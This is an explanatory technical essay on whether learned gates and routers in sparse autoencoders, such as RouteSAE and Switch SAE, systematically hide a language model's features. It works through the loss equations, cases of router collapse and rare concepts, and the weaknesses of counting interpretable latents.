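# Do learned gates in sparse autoencoders hide some of a model's features?

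## Sparse autoencoders, gates and routers

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It reconstructs each snapshot of that activity from a few entries in a large learned dictionary, and researchers hope that each entry represents something a person can recognise, such as French text or a mention of marriage. SAEs are among the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does by analysing its internal computations. Since 2024, several research groups have added a learned gate that chooses, for each input, which part of the dictionary to use or which layer of the model to read. The gate reduces the computation needed for very large dictionaries, or lets one dictionary serve many layers. But the SAE doesn't use the parts or layers that the gate skips, so a concept can be active in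 the model and missing from the SAE's output. It is an open question how often this happens and whether it consistently affects the same kinds of concept.

### Activations, layers and crowded dimensions

Large language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. The numbers at any point in the model are its activations at that point. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the path through the stack as a residual stream, which is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from this sum and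 adds its output back, so what it adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) tested whether a concept stays readable at every layer after the layer that introduces it, using a single SAE trained on the residual stream of every layer at once. For a given token, a dictionary entry was often active at only one layer, and that layer differed from token to token. Activity spread over more layers in larger models. The choice of layer can therefore determine which concepts an SAE detects, even if the information persists.

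A second complication is that the stream has a limited number of dimensions. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use in many experiments, the stream holds 768 numbers per token, so the model could store only 768 features if each had its own axis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions when the features are sparse, meaning that each is inactive on most inputs. The networks store these features along overlapping directions, which causes some interference. This is called superposition.

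*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Dai Shi, Xiaoyu Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example with three features whose directions lie 120° apart in a plane. When one feature is active, a reading along its own direction gives its full strength, and readings along the other two directions each give minus half of it. Discarding the negative readings recovers the right answer exactly. Superposition works because interfering features are rarely active together. If all three are active at equal strength, they sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish the result from an input with no active features.

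### The TopK SAE

An SAE tries to recover those overlapping directions from the activations alone, without labels. The version that most gated designs build on is the TopK SAE, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, scaled up to 16 million dictionary entries on activations from GPT-4. Three lines define it:

z = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

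loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

Here x is the activation vector and b is a learned offset. The encoder matrix E has one row per latent (dictionary entry), and multiplying by E gives each latent a score. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder matrix D holds one direction per latent, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the surviving latents' directions, each multiplied by its latent's score. Training adjusts E, D and b to reduce the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. Earlier SAEs had no fixed k and instead penalized total latent strength, which as a side effect pushed every strength toward zero. TopK removes the penalty and lets the researcher set the number of active latents directly.

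Suppose an SAE has learned all three directions in the same plane perfectly: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Its encoder rows equal these directions, b is zero, and k = 1. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 3, the activation is (3, 0) and the scores are 3, −1.5 and −1.5. TopK keeps the 3, the decoder returns (3, 0), and the loss is zero.

Adding feature 2 at strength 2 moves the activation to (2, 1.73) and changes the scores to 2, 0.5 and −2.5. TopK keeps only latent 1, so the reconstruction is (2, 0) and the loss is 3. Feature 2 is missing from the output, even though it is in the activation and the dictionary has a perfect latent for it. With k = 2, it would appear at strength 0.5 instead of its true strength of 2, and the loss would fall to 1.75.

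A latent outside the top k contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the reconstruction loss provides no gradient to adjust it on that input. Some latents stop entering the top k altogether. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens, and they found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones.

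Calling an SAE's units "latents" avoids assuming that they match the model's features. A feature is something the studied model represents, whether or not any latent matches it, and an SAE's user has to establish the match. SAEs can miss much of what a model represents. The survey by Shi and colleagues reports an experiment on a transformer trained on chess transcripts, where the true state of the board is known. The best SAEs scored 0.48 out of 1 on coverage, which in this experiment measures how well a single latent classifies each board property. SAEs trained on a chess model with random weights scored 0.11, so the best SAEs had learned something about the board. But linear probes, simple classifiers that researchers train with labels on the same activations, scored 0.98, so the SAEs had also left a good deal out.

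### The mixture-of-experts layer

Most routers in interpretability tools are modeled on those in mixture-of-experts (MoE) language models. An MoE layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each input. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) describes the basic form. The router multiplies the input by a learned matrix to get one score per expert, then keeps the k highest scores. A softmax exponentiates these scores and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The layer outputs the weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs.

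With four experts, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k = 2, expert 1 gets a weight of 0.73 and expert 2 gets 0.27, and the output is the weighted sum of their outputs. Experts 3 and 4 don't run, which saves computation. *Eigenvectors of Experts are Training-free Non-collapsing Routers* (2026) describes the arrangement in transformers, where the experts replace a layer's MLP and the softmax is applied to all the experts' scores before the top k are selected. The two weights are then 0.64 and 0.24, unless the designer rescales them, but the same experts are selected. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a current open model from Google, sends each token to 8 of 128 experts, according to Bistras and Johnson (2026) in *The Router Already Knows*.

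Because the router and experts train together, the experts that the router favours improve faster, and it then chooses them more often. Shazeer and colleagues saw their router settle on the same few experts this way, so they added a penalty for uneven use, an early load-balancing loss.

*Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) notes a structural connection between SAEs and MoE models, and their formulas support it. Both score many components and output a weighted sum of the few that score highest. A TopK SAE is roughly an MoE layer with thousands of tiny experts, each able to produce only one fixed direction. Evidence about MoE routers is therefore relevant to SAE gates, but the comparison is imperfect because MoE routers are trained to help predict text, while SAE gates are trained to help rebuild activations, and these goals may favour different concepts.

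### Five kinds of gate

A gate is any rule that decides, for each input, which latents, sub-dictionaries or layers may contribute. By that definition TopK is already a gate. A router is a learned gate that chooses among whole experts or layers. Interpretability tools now contain five kinds of gate:

- A gate on single latents opens or shuts each dictionary entry separately, as in the Gated SAE from *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, where one path of the encoder settles whether a latent fires and another how strongly.
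- A router over expert dictionaries sends each activation to one of several small SAEs, as in the Switch SAE from *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) by Mudide, Engels and colleagues.
- A router over layers picks the layer whose activation the SAE will read, as in RouteSAE, from *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) by Wei Shi, Sihang Li and colleagues.
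- A parent latent opens a sub-dictionary of its own, as in the hierarchical SAE from *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) by Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, where a latent for "corgi" can fire only if the latent for "dog" does.
- A router inherited from the studied model reuses a choice the model has already made, as in the NR-SAE of Bistras and Johnson, where the experts that Gemma 4 selects for a token determine which dictionaries open.

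These designs differ in how many latents they leave unscored. A gate on single latents computes a score for every latent and then drops some. Routers over dictionaries and parent latents don't score the latents they exclude, however well those latents would have matched. *Digging Deeper* (2026) also uses parent latents. Its sub-latents contribute only when their parent is active, so one wrong decision about a parent excludes all of its sub-latents. NR-SAE leaves 61,440 of its 65,536 latents unscored at each token, but this loses nothing because those latents describe the outputs of experts that did not run. A router that the SAE learns for itself may skip latents that would have matched.

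### Three ways for a concept to stay hidden

A concept is a feature that people can name and label examples of, so that they can test whether a dictionary detects it. A hidden concept is one that the model represents but the gated SAE fails to detect. Calling a concept hidden therefore requires checking that the model represents it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the model did not represent the least important features, so no dictionary could recover them. The chess experiment used linear probes for this kind of check. On 6 of 15 strategy concepts, even the probes had F1 scores below 0.95 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms in one number), and the dictionaries also did worst on those concepts.

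The simplest reason a concept stays hidden is that no latent learned it. The dictionary may be too small, or the latent that might have learned the concept may have died early in training. Forcing the gate open cannot recover a concept that the dictionary lacks.

A latent can also exist while its gate stays shut, as happened to latent 2 in the numerical example. A router can do the same on a larger scale. If the latent for Basque text is in one expert dictionary and the router sends a Basque sentence to another, the output omits the concept even though the SAE has a latent for it. This can also happen without a router. Shi and colleagues' survey describes a latent in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, an earlier Google model, that fires on words beginning with S. It agrees well with a labelled probe (F1 of 0.81) but does not fire on the token "short", where a latent specific to that word fires and carries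 the first-letter information instead. Researchers call this absorption.

The concept can also be spread over several latents, none of which represents it alone. The survey gives an example from GPT-2 small, on a task that involves identifying which person in a sentence receives something. A binary position attribute was spread over at least ten latents, each of which fired on a small set of prompts with no evident theme. The information still reaches the output, but someone who inspects latents one at a time will not find the concept.

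Tests do not always distinguish these cases. Gao and colleagues looked for known concepts using 61 labelled datasets. For each dataset, they fitted a one-variable classifier to every latent and kept the best result. A scattered concept would do badly on this test, as would one that no latent learned. But the classifier uses each latent's value from before the TopK step, so a latent can pass the test even if TopK then removes it. In the numerical example, the SAE could pass the test for feature 2. The test measures what the dictionary has learned, but auditing the gates also requires checking which features pass through them.

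### What "systematic" adds

Training any SAE involves chance, starting with its random initial weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that the overlap between two runs shrinks as the dictionary grows and as k rises. A concept missing from a single SAE is therefore weak evidence about that SAE's design. A loss is systematic when the same kinds of concept go missing across runs with different random seeds. Pooling two dictionaries recovers both concepts if one run misses Basque and the other misses chess notation, but more runs will not help if every run misses the rarer languages.

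Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed measurements of this kind in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random seed, and counted a latent as reappearing if another run contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average chance of reappearance was about 0.75, but few latents were near that average. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none.

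The latents in that smaller group fire on about 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and mostly respond to surface forms such as word fragments, capitals and punctuation. Removing them does little harm to the reconstruction. Their directions also fall within a subspace that does recur across runs, which suggests that each run divides the same subspace differently. Counting lost latents individually would make the losses look more random than they are, so it is better to count kinds of concept. Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs varied across runs without a router, so an auditor needs to compare runs in this way before attributing a loss to routing.

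Three positions on learned gates are worth testing. The first is that they hide features systematically, because training rewards a gate for how it handles common inputs, so the same kinds of rare concept keep falling outside the latents it selects. The second is that they reveal more features than they hide, because they save enough computation to make larger dictionaries, or dictionaries that span layers, practical. The third is that features go missing mainly for reasons unrelated to routing, such as the limit on active latents and randomness in training, and would also go missing from an SAE without a router.

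## The case that a learned gate will hide features

A router trained jointly with an SAE learns mainly from the SAE's reconstruction error, which doesn't measure how well the SAE covers the model's concepts. The router can lower this error by steering the SAE away from activations that are hard to reconstruct, so the SAE misses the concepts in them. The strongest version of this argument is that the training objective itself favours the omission, so neither a new random seed nor a larger dictionary would recover the missing concepts.

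No author appears to assert the whole view. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) come closest in *ScopeSAE*. They trained their own copy of RouteSAE, the SAE with a router over layers, and found that its router chose the same layer for 99.4% of tokens. They attribute this to the objective, which they describe as "a systematic incentive for the router to collapse" onto the layer that is easiest to reconstruct. But they did not test this explanation by retraining RouteSAE with a different loss, and they counted interpretable latents without checking for particular concepts. The argument about rare concepts comes from work on SAEs without a router, and the remaining steps have to be derived from RouteSAE's published equations.

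### How RouteSAE chooses a layer

Wei Shi and colleagues designed RouteSAE because features peak at different depths. Word-level features, such as mentions of the Olympics, tend to be strongest in early layers, while patterns that span a sentence, such as "more X than Y", tend to be strongest later. RouteSAE puts a small router in front of a single TopK SAE. In the published experiments the router covers layers 3 to 11 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model from 2024 with 16 layers and 2,048 numbers per token in its residual stream. For each token, RouteSAE computes:

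v = x₃ + x₄ + … + x₁₁

α = Wv

p = softmax(α)

s = the layer with the largest pᵢ

r = pₛxₛ

r̂ = D·TopK(E(r − b)) + b

loss = ‖r − r̂‖²

The first line adds up the activations of the nine layers. The router's matrix W turns that sum into one score per layer, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. RouteSAE then takes the most probable layer, s, and multiplies that layer's activation by its probability. The scaled vector, r, is the SAE's only input and its only reconstruction target.

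The scaling lets the router learn. Picking the largest of nine numbers provides no useful gradient, because a small change in the scores usually leaves the pick unchanged. Multiplying by pₛ makes the loss depend on that probability, so the gradient reaches W through it.

RouteSAE's loss has no balancing term. By contrast, Mudide and colleagues describe the Switch SAE's training method as balancing reconstruction against the use of its experts. RouteSAE's loss also leaves out the error for the eight layers it did not read, which affect the result only through the router's scores. A crosscoder is a dictionary that encodes several layers jointly. *fmxcoders* (2026) describes crosscoder training as minimizing the squared error across all the layers, so a crosscoder that neglects a layer has a higher loss.

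### What the loss rewards

What follows is a derivation from these equations, not a result that Shi and colleagues report. Suppose the offset b is zero. Multiplying the SAE's input by a positive number p multiplies every latent's score by p and leaves their order unchanged. TopK therefore keeps the same latents, each at p times its former strength, and the reconstruction is also p times what it was. The loss becomes

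loss = ‖px − px̂‖² = p²‖x − x̂‖² = p²e

where x is the chosen layer's activation, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it without scaling, and e is the squared error between them.

Training can reduce p²e by choosing a layer with a smaller e, or by lowering p. Lowering p does nothing for the quality of the reconstruction. With two layers whose errors are 0.10 and 0.20, the loss takes these values:

| Chosen layer | Loss at p = 1 | Loss at p = 0.5 |
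|---|---|---|
| Easier layer (e = 0.10) | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| Harder layer (e = 0.20) | 0.20 | 0.05 |

At equal probability, the easier layer always has the lower loss. But the harder layer at p = 0.5 has a lower loss than the easier layer at p = 1, even though the SAE's error on it is twice as large. Halving the probability cuts the loss to a quarter without changing any latents. The winning probability cannot fall below 0.5 with two layers, but with nine it can fall to 1/9, which divides the loss by 81 relative to p = 1.

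The incentive remains when the offset is nonzero, though the algebra is messier. If p is about the same for every token, the SAE can shrink b in proportion, and the factor of p² returns.

In RouteSAE with a zero offset, dividing the error by the squared length of the target vector would remove the reward for low probabilities, but it would also remove the router's only gradient. The factor p² would appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel, so the loss would no longer depend on p. Zeng and colleagues use a loss of this kind for their own design, ScopeSAE, which avoids the problem because it has no learned router. ScopeSAE uses the language model's gradients to estimate how much worse the next-token prediction would be if a layer's activation were zero, and it reads the layer with the largest estimate.

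The derivation also shows a weakness in the argument. The loss favours the easier layer, but gradient descent involves no comparison of two layers on the same token. Each step lowers the score of the layer the router chose, in proportion to that layer's error, and raises the other scores. An easier layer stays ahead only because its score falls more slowly. If the router in the example is close to a tie, the harder layer's score falls twice as much each time it is chosen, so the router would choose the easier layer on about two steps out of three, a clear preference but far below 99.4%. Reaching 99.4% would require the SAE to become better at whichever layer it reads most, which would lower that layer's error and strengthen the preference. MoE training has a similar feedback loop.

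Shi and colleagues observe that SAEs reconstruct deeper layers less accurately, probably because features there are more abstract and entangled. Training should therefore push the gate toward the shallowest layer available. In Zeng and colleagues' run, the gate favoured layer 3, the shallowest of the nine.

Shi and colleagues also found that the router's weights change with the size of the dictionary and the number of active latents. These settings affect the SAE's error at each layer, so the derivation implies that the weights should change too. If the weights instead reflected the depth at which the language model does its work, the settings should make little difference, because they don't alter the language model.

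### How a concept disappears while the loss falls

Suppose a sentence contains a comparison of the form "more X than Y", which the language model represents only at the harder, deeper layer. Early in training, the router picks that layer with probability near 1. The SAE's latent for this comparison fires, and the loss on this token is 0.20.

Later, the router picks the easier layer with a probability just above 0.5. The loss is now about 0.025, an eighth of what it was. The easier layer accounts for a factor of two and the lower probability for a factor of four. A researcher watching the training curve would see only this improvement, but the SAE's output no longer includes the comparison, because the vector that the SAE receives no longer contains it. Raising k or adding latents would not recover it.

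A router that prefers shallow layers hides more features than one that prefers deep layers would. The residual stream is a running sum, so a later layer's activation still contains much of the earlier information, but layer 3 cannot contain a pattern that the model first computes at layer 8. A router that settles on layer 3 therefore gives the SAE no access to anything the model computes afterwards, which is likely to include sentence-level and more abstract concepts. Settling on layer 11 would still hide some features, because a latent is often active at only one layer for a given token.

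Shi and colleagues' experiments show that reconstruction error can be a poor guide to what an SAE has learned. They tried a "soft" router, which gives the SAE a probability-weighted sum of activations from all nine layers instead of one scaled activation. Its normalized error was lower at every k tested, at 0.105 to 0.129 compared with 0.155 to 0.174 for the standard version. Yet it produced between 5 and 44 interpretable latents, while the standard version produced more than 4,000. They caution against comparing errors across different kinds of input, but that makes it hard to explain a more than ninetyfold gap in the number of latents. They think the soft router weights the layers inaccurately and mixes in noise.

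### Flat weights and one-sided choices

Shi and colleagues did not see the collapse that Zeng and colleagues describe. On average, their router gave more weight to the shallowest and deepest layers than to the middle ones, which they interpreted as a balanced use of the layers.

Average weights, however, don't show how often the router chose each layer. Suppose the router gives layer 3 a probability of 0.12 on every token and gives each of the other eight layers 0.11. The average profile is almost flat, but RouteSAE reads layer 3 every time because it uses only the layer with the largest probability. The incentive toward low probabilities would produce this sort of pattern. A router that was certain about every token and chose all nine layers equally often would also have a flat profile. Shi and colleagues' profile is therefore consistent with collapse but doesn't establish it. The 99.4%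 comes from a separate training run, and the original router may have spread its choices.

Other published details suggest that the original router was not close to uniform. Shi and colleagues list examples of latents firing at strengths between about 15 and 29. If these strengths come from scaled inputs, and if their normalization gives each of the 2,048 numbers in an activation vector a variance near one, the vector has a length of about 45 before scaling. A probability of 0.12 would shrink it to about 5, and a latent with a direction of unit length could hardly reach a strength of 29 on so short a vector. The probability on that token was more likely above 0.6. If both assumptions hold, the pressure toward low probabilities was weaker in practice than the loss alone would suggest, and the view depends more on the preference for easy layers.

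### Why average error barely registers rare concepts

Missing a concept in a layer that RouteSAE doesn't read adds nothing to its loss, however common the concept is. If the concept is in the activation that an SAE has to reconstruct, missing it does raise the loss, but only in proportion to how often the concept occurs. This happens when a Switch SAE sends the activation to an expert with no suitable latent.

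Suppose a concept appears on one token in 100,000, and missing it adds 0.5 to the error on those tokens. The average error rises by 0.000005. If the average error is about 0.16, a change to the router that cuts the error on ordinary tokens by 0.1% lowers the average by 0.00016, which is 32 times as much. Training would make that change even if it meant losing the concept completely.

The same dilution slows the learning of latents. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, show that averaging over inputs multiplies the gradient for an isolated feature's direction by the fraction of inputs on which the feature is active. With plain gradient descent, the ratio of the slowest direction's learning time to the fastest's is at least the ratio of the highest feature frequency to the lowest. If frequency falls in inverse proportion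 to rank, the slowest direction in a dictionary of 16,384 features takes at least 16,384 times as long to learn as the fastest. Adam, the optimizer that RouteSAE and many other SAEs use, rescales gradients and reduces this lower bound to its square root in the paper's simplified setting, so the slowest direction still takes at least 128 times as long.

A router can make the shortage worse. RouteSAE trains on about 100 million tokens, so a concept that appears once in 100,000 tokens appears about 1,000 times. Suppose the concept is readable only at a deep layer, and the router sends 99.4% of tokens to layer 3 whether or not the concept is present. The SAE would then get at most six usable examples during training. An expert dictionary has a milder version of this problem if the router splits a concept's examples among several experts.

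Real failures of this kind are easy to find, but the clearest ones involve no router. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports a search for a latent that detects purple underparts in bird photographs. The best match retrieved four images, none of which showed the attribute. The paper attributes this to the data containing too few such birds for the SAE to learn a dedicated latent. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) note that a large SAE from Anthropic had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but not for smaller places such as individual coffee shops. These cases support the claim that training to minimise average error neglects rare concepts. Since this happens without a router, the case against routers depends on showing that a router makes an SAE miss more features.

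Muhamed and colleagues proposed changing the average itself. Their tilted loss is

L(t) = (1/t) · log(average of exp(t·Lᵢ))

where Lᵢ is the loss on input i. When t is close to zero, L(t) is the ordinary average, and as t grows it approaches the largest single loss. Take 999 inputs with a loss of 0.1 and one with a loss of 1. The ordinary average is 0.101, so the one bad input hardly shows. With t = 50 the tilted loss is 0.86. Muhamed and colleagues found that SAEs trained this way on a specialised subject detected concepts better, in exchange for less precise control over individual concepts.

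Tilting reweights tokens by their loss, so it would help a router over expert dictionaries, where a badly reconstructed rare input would have a high loss. It would do little for RouteSAE. When the router reads a layer that lacks the concept, the SAE may still reconstruct that layer very well, so the token's loss would not reflect the missing concept.

### What the view predicts

If the objective is responsible, routers trained with different random seeds should settle on the same layer, the one with the lowest reconstruction error. The same kinds of concepts should also be missing from each run. For RouteSAE, these should mostly be concepts that the model computes after the favoured layer. If the routers settle on different layers while the errors are stable, that would suggest chance.

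The most direct test is to compare RouteSAE with an SAE that has no router and reads a deeper layer, using the same dictionary size, k and training data. If routing hides features, the SAE without a router should detect concepts that RouteSAE misses. If it misses them too, routing was not the cause. Rare concepts need a finer comparison because every SAE tends to miss them. Among concepts that labelled probes can read equally well, the miss rate should rise more steeply with rarity when there is a router. If it rose equally steeply with and without one, rarity alone would explain the misses.

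If one-sided routing hides concepts, then training RouteSAE with a loss that counts errors at every layer, or that penalizes uneven use of the layers, should recover missing concepts as well as spread the router's choices. If the choices even out but coverage stays the same, one-sided routing did not hide the concepts.

The view makes a weaker prediction for gates that training cannot adjust. In NR-SAE, which reuses the language model's own router, Bistras and Johnson multiply each selected expert's error by its router weight before squaring, so the loss contains a squared weight similar to the p² in RouteSAE. But the router is frozen, so training cannot lower the weights or avoid an expert that is hard to reconstruct. The weights still affect how much each error counts, and an error at a weight of 0.1 counts a ninth as much as the same error at 0.3. The view could therefore explain some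 neglect of concepts in low-weight experts, but not a collapse onto experts that are easy to reconstruct.

ScopeSAE's rule for choosing layers is also independent of the SAE's error, and it spreads its choices much more evenly, with 15.4% of tokens at layer 3, 17.8% at layer 11 and roughly 8% to 10% at each layer between. But ScopeSAE still reads only one layer per token, and it favours whatever matters for the next token. Zeng and colleagues found that the part of the activation ScopeSAE fails to reconstruct is even less aligned with the next-token gradient than a random vector, with an average cosine similarity of 0.010 against 0.018. Such an SAE should therefore do worst on concepts that the model represents but does not need for the next token. If it detects those concepts as well as others, that would be evidence against the claim that a gate's selection criterion determines what it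 hides.

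## The case that learned routing finds more features than it hides

An SAE that reads one layer skips all the other layers on every token. A router that reads layer 5 for one token and layer 10 for the next may also miss concepts, but it can find features in both layers, which a one-layer SAE can't do. On this view, the router is therefore the better of the two. The same argument applies to gates over dictionaries, which leave most latents unscored but make much larger dictionaries computationally practical. Most of the supporting evidence consists of latent counts and reconstruction errors, which measure coverage only indirectly.

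### What a one-layer SAE misses

Shi and colleagues illustrate the premise with two latents in Pythia-160m, a small open model. One responds to terms for visual media and is strongest in the early layers, then fades steadily. The other responds to expressions of time and grows stronger with depth. An SAE at either end of the model would pick up one of them only weakly.

Two examples don't establish how common this is. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* provides a broader measurement. Its SAE treats the activation at each layer as a separate training example, so a token in a 12-layer model supplies 12 examples, and one set of latents has to serve them all. The main experiments used Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a billion tokens of text and k = 32. To measure how far a latent's activity spreads, the researchers turned its strengths on each token into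 a distribution over layers:

P(ℓ | t, j) = hⱼ(t, ℓ) / [hⱼ(t, 1) + hⱼ(t, 2) + … + hⱼ(t, n)]

Here hⱼ(t, ℓ) is the strength of latent j on token t at layer ℓ, and n is the number of layers. The variance of this distribution is zero if the latent is active at only one layer and grows as its activity spreads across layers.

Suppose a latent has strength 3 at layer 2 and strength 1 at layer 3 on one token. It has the same pattern at layers 5 and 6 on a second token, and at layers 8 and 9 on a third. The variance of the layer number, weighted by strength, is 0.19 on each token but 6.19 when the three tokens are pooled, because the latent is active at different layers on different tokens. The single-token variance is 3% of the pooled variance.

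In the trained SAEs, that share was about 1% to 10%. The pooled variance for one latent was 54% to 88% of the variance for all latents together. A typical latent was therefore active across much of the model's depth, but only in a narrow band of layers on any one token.

No fixed layer would suit such a latent, which is a good reason to choose the layer separately for each token. But RouteSAE reads only one layer per token, and a token usually carries several concepts, whose latents may be active at different layers. If "Olympics" is clearest at layer 4 and a comparison on the same token is clearest at layer 10, even a perfect router misses one of them, unless the residual stream keeps it readable at the other layer.

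### Can another layer make up for a skipped one?

What layer 4 adds about the Olympics normally stays in the stream, but an SAE applied to layer 10 may still fail to detect it. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* found that activation vectors grew longer with depth. Suppose a feature contributes 5 units to a vector of length 20 and, at a later layer, the same 5 units to a vector of length 60. Once the SAE has rescaled both vectors to the same length, the feature is a third as strong in the later one, and its latent may no longer be among the top 32. The researchers did not isolate this mechanism, but they suggest that the growing changes to the stream may be an obstacle for SAEs.

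A feature's direction can also change from layer to layer. The same researchers tried to correct for this with the tuned lens, a learned transformation for each layer that maps its activations into the final layer's coordinates. If latents became inactive only because directions had changed, the correction should have kept them active over many more layers. On a single token, it spread their activity across somewhat more layers, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

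A router that prefers shallow layers may lose less than its position suggests, because much of what an SAE would reconstruct at a deep layer can be predicted linearly from activations several layers earlier. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) fitted affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus an offset) that predict a token's activation at a later layer from its activation at an earlier one. The maps explained a large fraction of the variance in Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-9B, though in Gemma the fraction fell as the layers got farther apart.

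However, the part that the maps cannot predict matters more than its size implies. Poduval and colleagues trained later-layer SAEs on that part alone and compared them with ordinary SAEs at the same four layers of Pythia-1.4B. The ordinary SAEs recovered more of the original variance (82% to 90%, compared with 78% to 86%), but the SAEs trained on the unpredicted part better preserved the model's next-token predictions when reconstructions of clean activations replaced all four layers. At k = 40, a classifier using five latents from the SAEs trained on the unpredicted part identified labelled concepts with 87.9% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the ordinary SAEs. In Gemma-2-9B, the accuracy of a single latent was 84.0%, compared with 78.6% for the ordinary SAEs. The ordinary SAEs usually did better on a different Pythia test, which measured how well an unwanted attribute could be removed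 without damaging the useful signal.

These maps work on one token at a time, so they probably miss much of the information that attention brings in from other tokens, which sentence-level patterns depend on. The residual stream is therefore only a partial substitute for reading every layer, and probably a worse one for the sentence-level concepts that a shallow router may already miss.

Multi-layer SAEs and ReSAEs read every layer they cover, so no gate can skip one, but they need more computation. Training a multi-layer SAE takes about as much computation as training a separate SAE for each layer. With nine layers, it would process nine activations per token, while RouteSAE processes one. The second view depends on RouteSAE detecting more concepts for the same computation, but Shi and colleagues did not compare it with a multi-layer SAE.

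### RouteSAE against a fixed layer

The experiments mainly compared RouteSAE with a TopK SAE that read only layer 11 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, about three-quarters of the way through the model, a common choice. RouteSAE had 16,384 latents, eight for each dimension of the residual stream. The training text came from OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages, and the tests used a further 10 million tokens.

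At k = 64, Shi and colleagues counted 4,194 interpretable latents in RouteSAE, which they report as 22.5% more than the baseline, implying about 3,420 for the baseline. They also had GPT-4o rate samples of latents from 1 to 5 on how consistently each latent's examples fit a pattern. RouteSAE averaged 4.49, or 22.3% higher than the baseline, which implies a baseline average of about 3.67.

RouteSAE's reconstructions also changed the model's next-token predictions less than the TopK SAE's did at the same k when they replaced the model's own activations. But RouteSAE makes the replacement at whichever layer the router picks, and the same size of error may do more damage at some layers than others. Shi and colleagues also steered the model with two of RouteSAE's latents. With the "Olympics" latent fixed at a strength of 20, the model answered a question about a proverb by mentioning a new Olympic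 Games. Raising a latent for "do everything in my power" gave another answer a more determined tone. Both latents evidently influence the output in the expected direction, but two chosen examples can't show how many others do.

The size of RouteSAE's advantage depends on k. The TopK SAE's average rating was above 4.0 at k = 48 and fell to around 3.7 at k = 72. RouteSAE's stayed between 4.33 and 4.49 for k from 48 to 68. It was 4.33 at k = 48, so RouteSAE led by at most about 8% there. RouteSAE's more distinctive strength is that its latents stay consistent when more are active.

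### How much of the gain comes from the router

Shi and colleagues also tried a random router, which gives every layer equal weight. It sometimes produced a larger number of interpretable latents than the learned router, but that number fell much faster as k rose. Its ratings were between the TopK SAE's and RouteSAE's, and its normalized reconstruction error was about 0.25, higher than RouteSAE's 0.155 to 0.174. Learning to choose therefore improved quality, but much of the increase in the number of interpretable latents seems to come from training on several layers, which doesn't require a learned choice.

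The random router also exposes a weakness in counting latents. Suppose a concept is readable at just one of the nine layers, and the router picks each layer equally often. The SAE could learn a good latent for the concept but detect it on only one in nine of the tokens where it occurs, and the latent would still count. A larger count is therefore evidence of a richer dictionary, but the gate can still hide features that the dictionary contains.

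Shi and colleagues counted a latent as "interpretable" if it had at least four contexts left after filtering. They kept only contexts in which the latent's strength exceeded 15, and at most the two strongest for each distinct token. No person or model checked what the latents meant at this stage. A latent that responds to only one token can keep at most two contexts, so the filter would remove it even if its meaning were clear. Two latents for the same concept would both count.

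An SAE that reads several layers might well learn a separate latent for each layer's version of a concept. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* tested for these duplicates by comparing the directions of all pairs of latents, and found few close matches. That is somewhat reassuring about RouteSAE, although the test would miss duplicates whose directions differ substantially.

The fixed threshold of 15 complicates the comparison further. RouteSAE multiplies its input by the winning probability, which lowers the strength of every latent. The TopK SAE does not, so the threshold may understate RouteSAE's lead over it. The threshold may also favour the random router, which probably passed on its chosen layer at or near full strength. If it had multiplied its input by 1/9, probably no latent would have reached 15, yet thousands did. A crosscoder kept only about 200 latents under the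 same threshold, and Shi and colleagues think a lower one would suit it better.

The ratings come from 100 latents per SAE, about 2% of RouteSAE's total. That sample is small, but the gap at k = 64 is about 0.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the standard error of the difference between two averages of 100 ratings cannot be much above 0.28. A bigger concern is that GPT-4o judged whether examples on which the latent had fired fit a pattern. A latent that fired on half of all mentions of the Olympics, and on nothing else, could score a perfect 5. The ratings therefore provide evidence about false alarms but almost none about the missed cases that coverage depends on.

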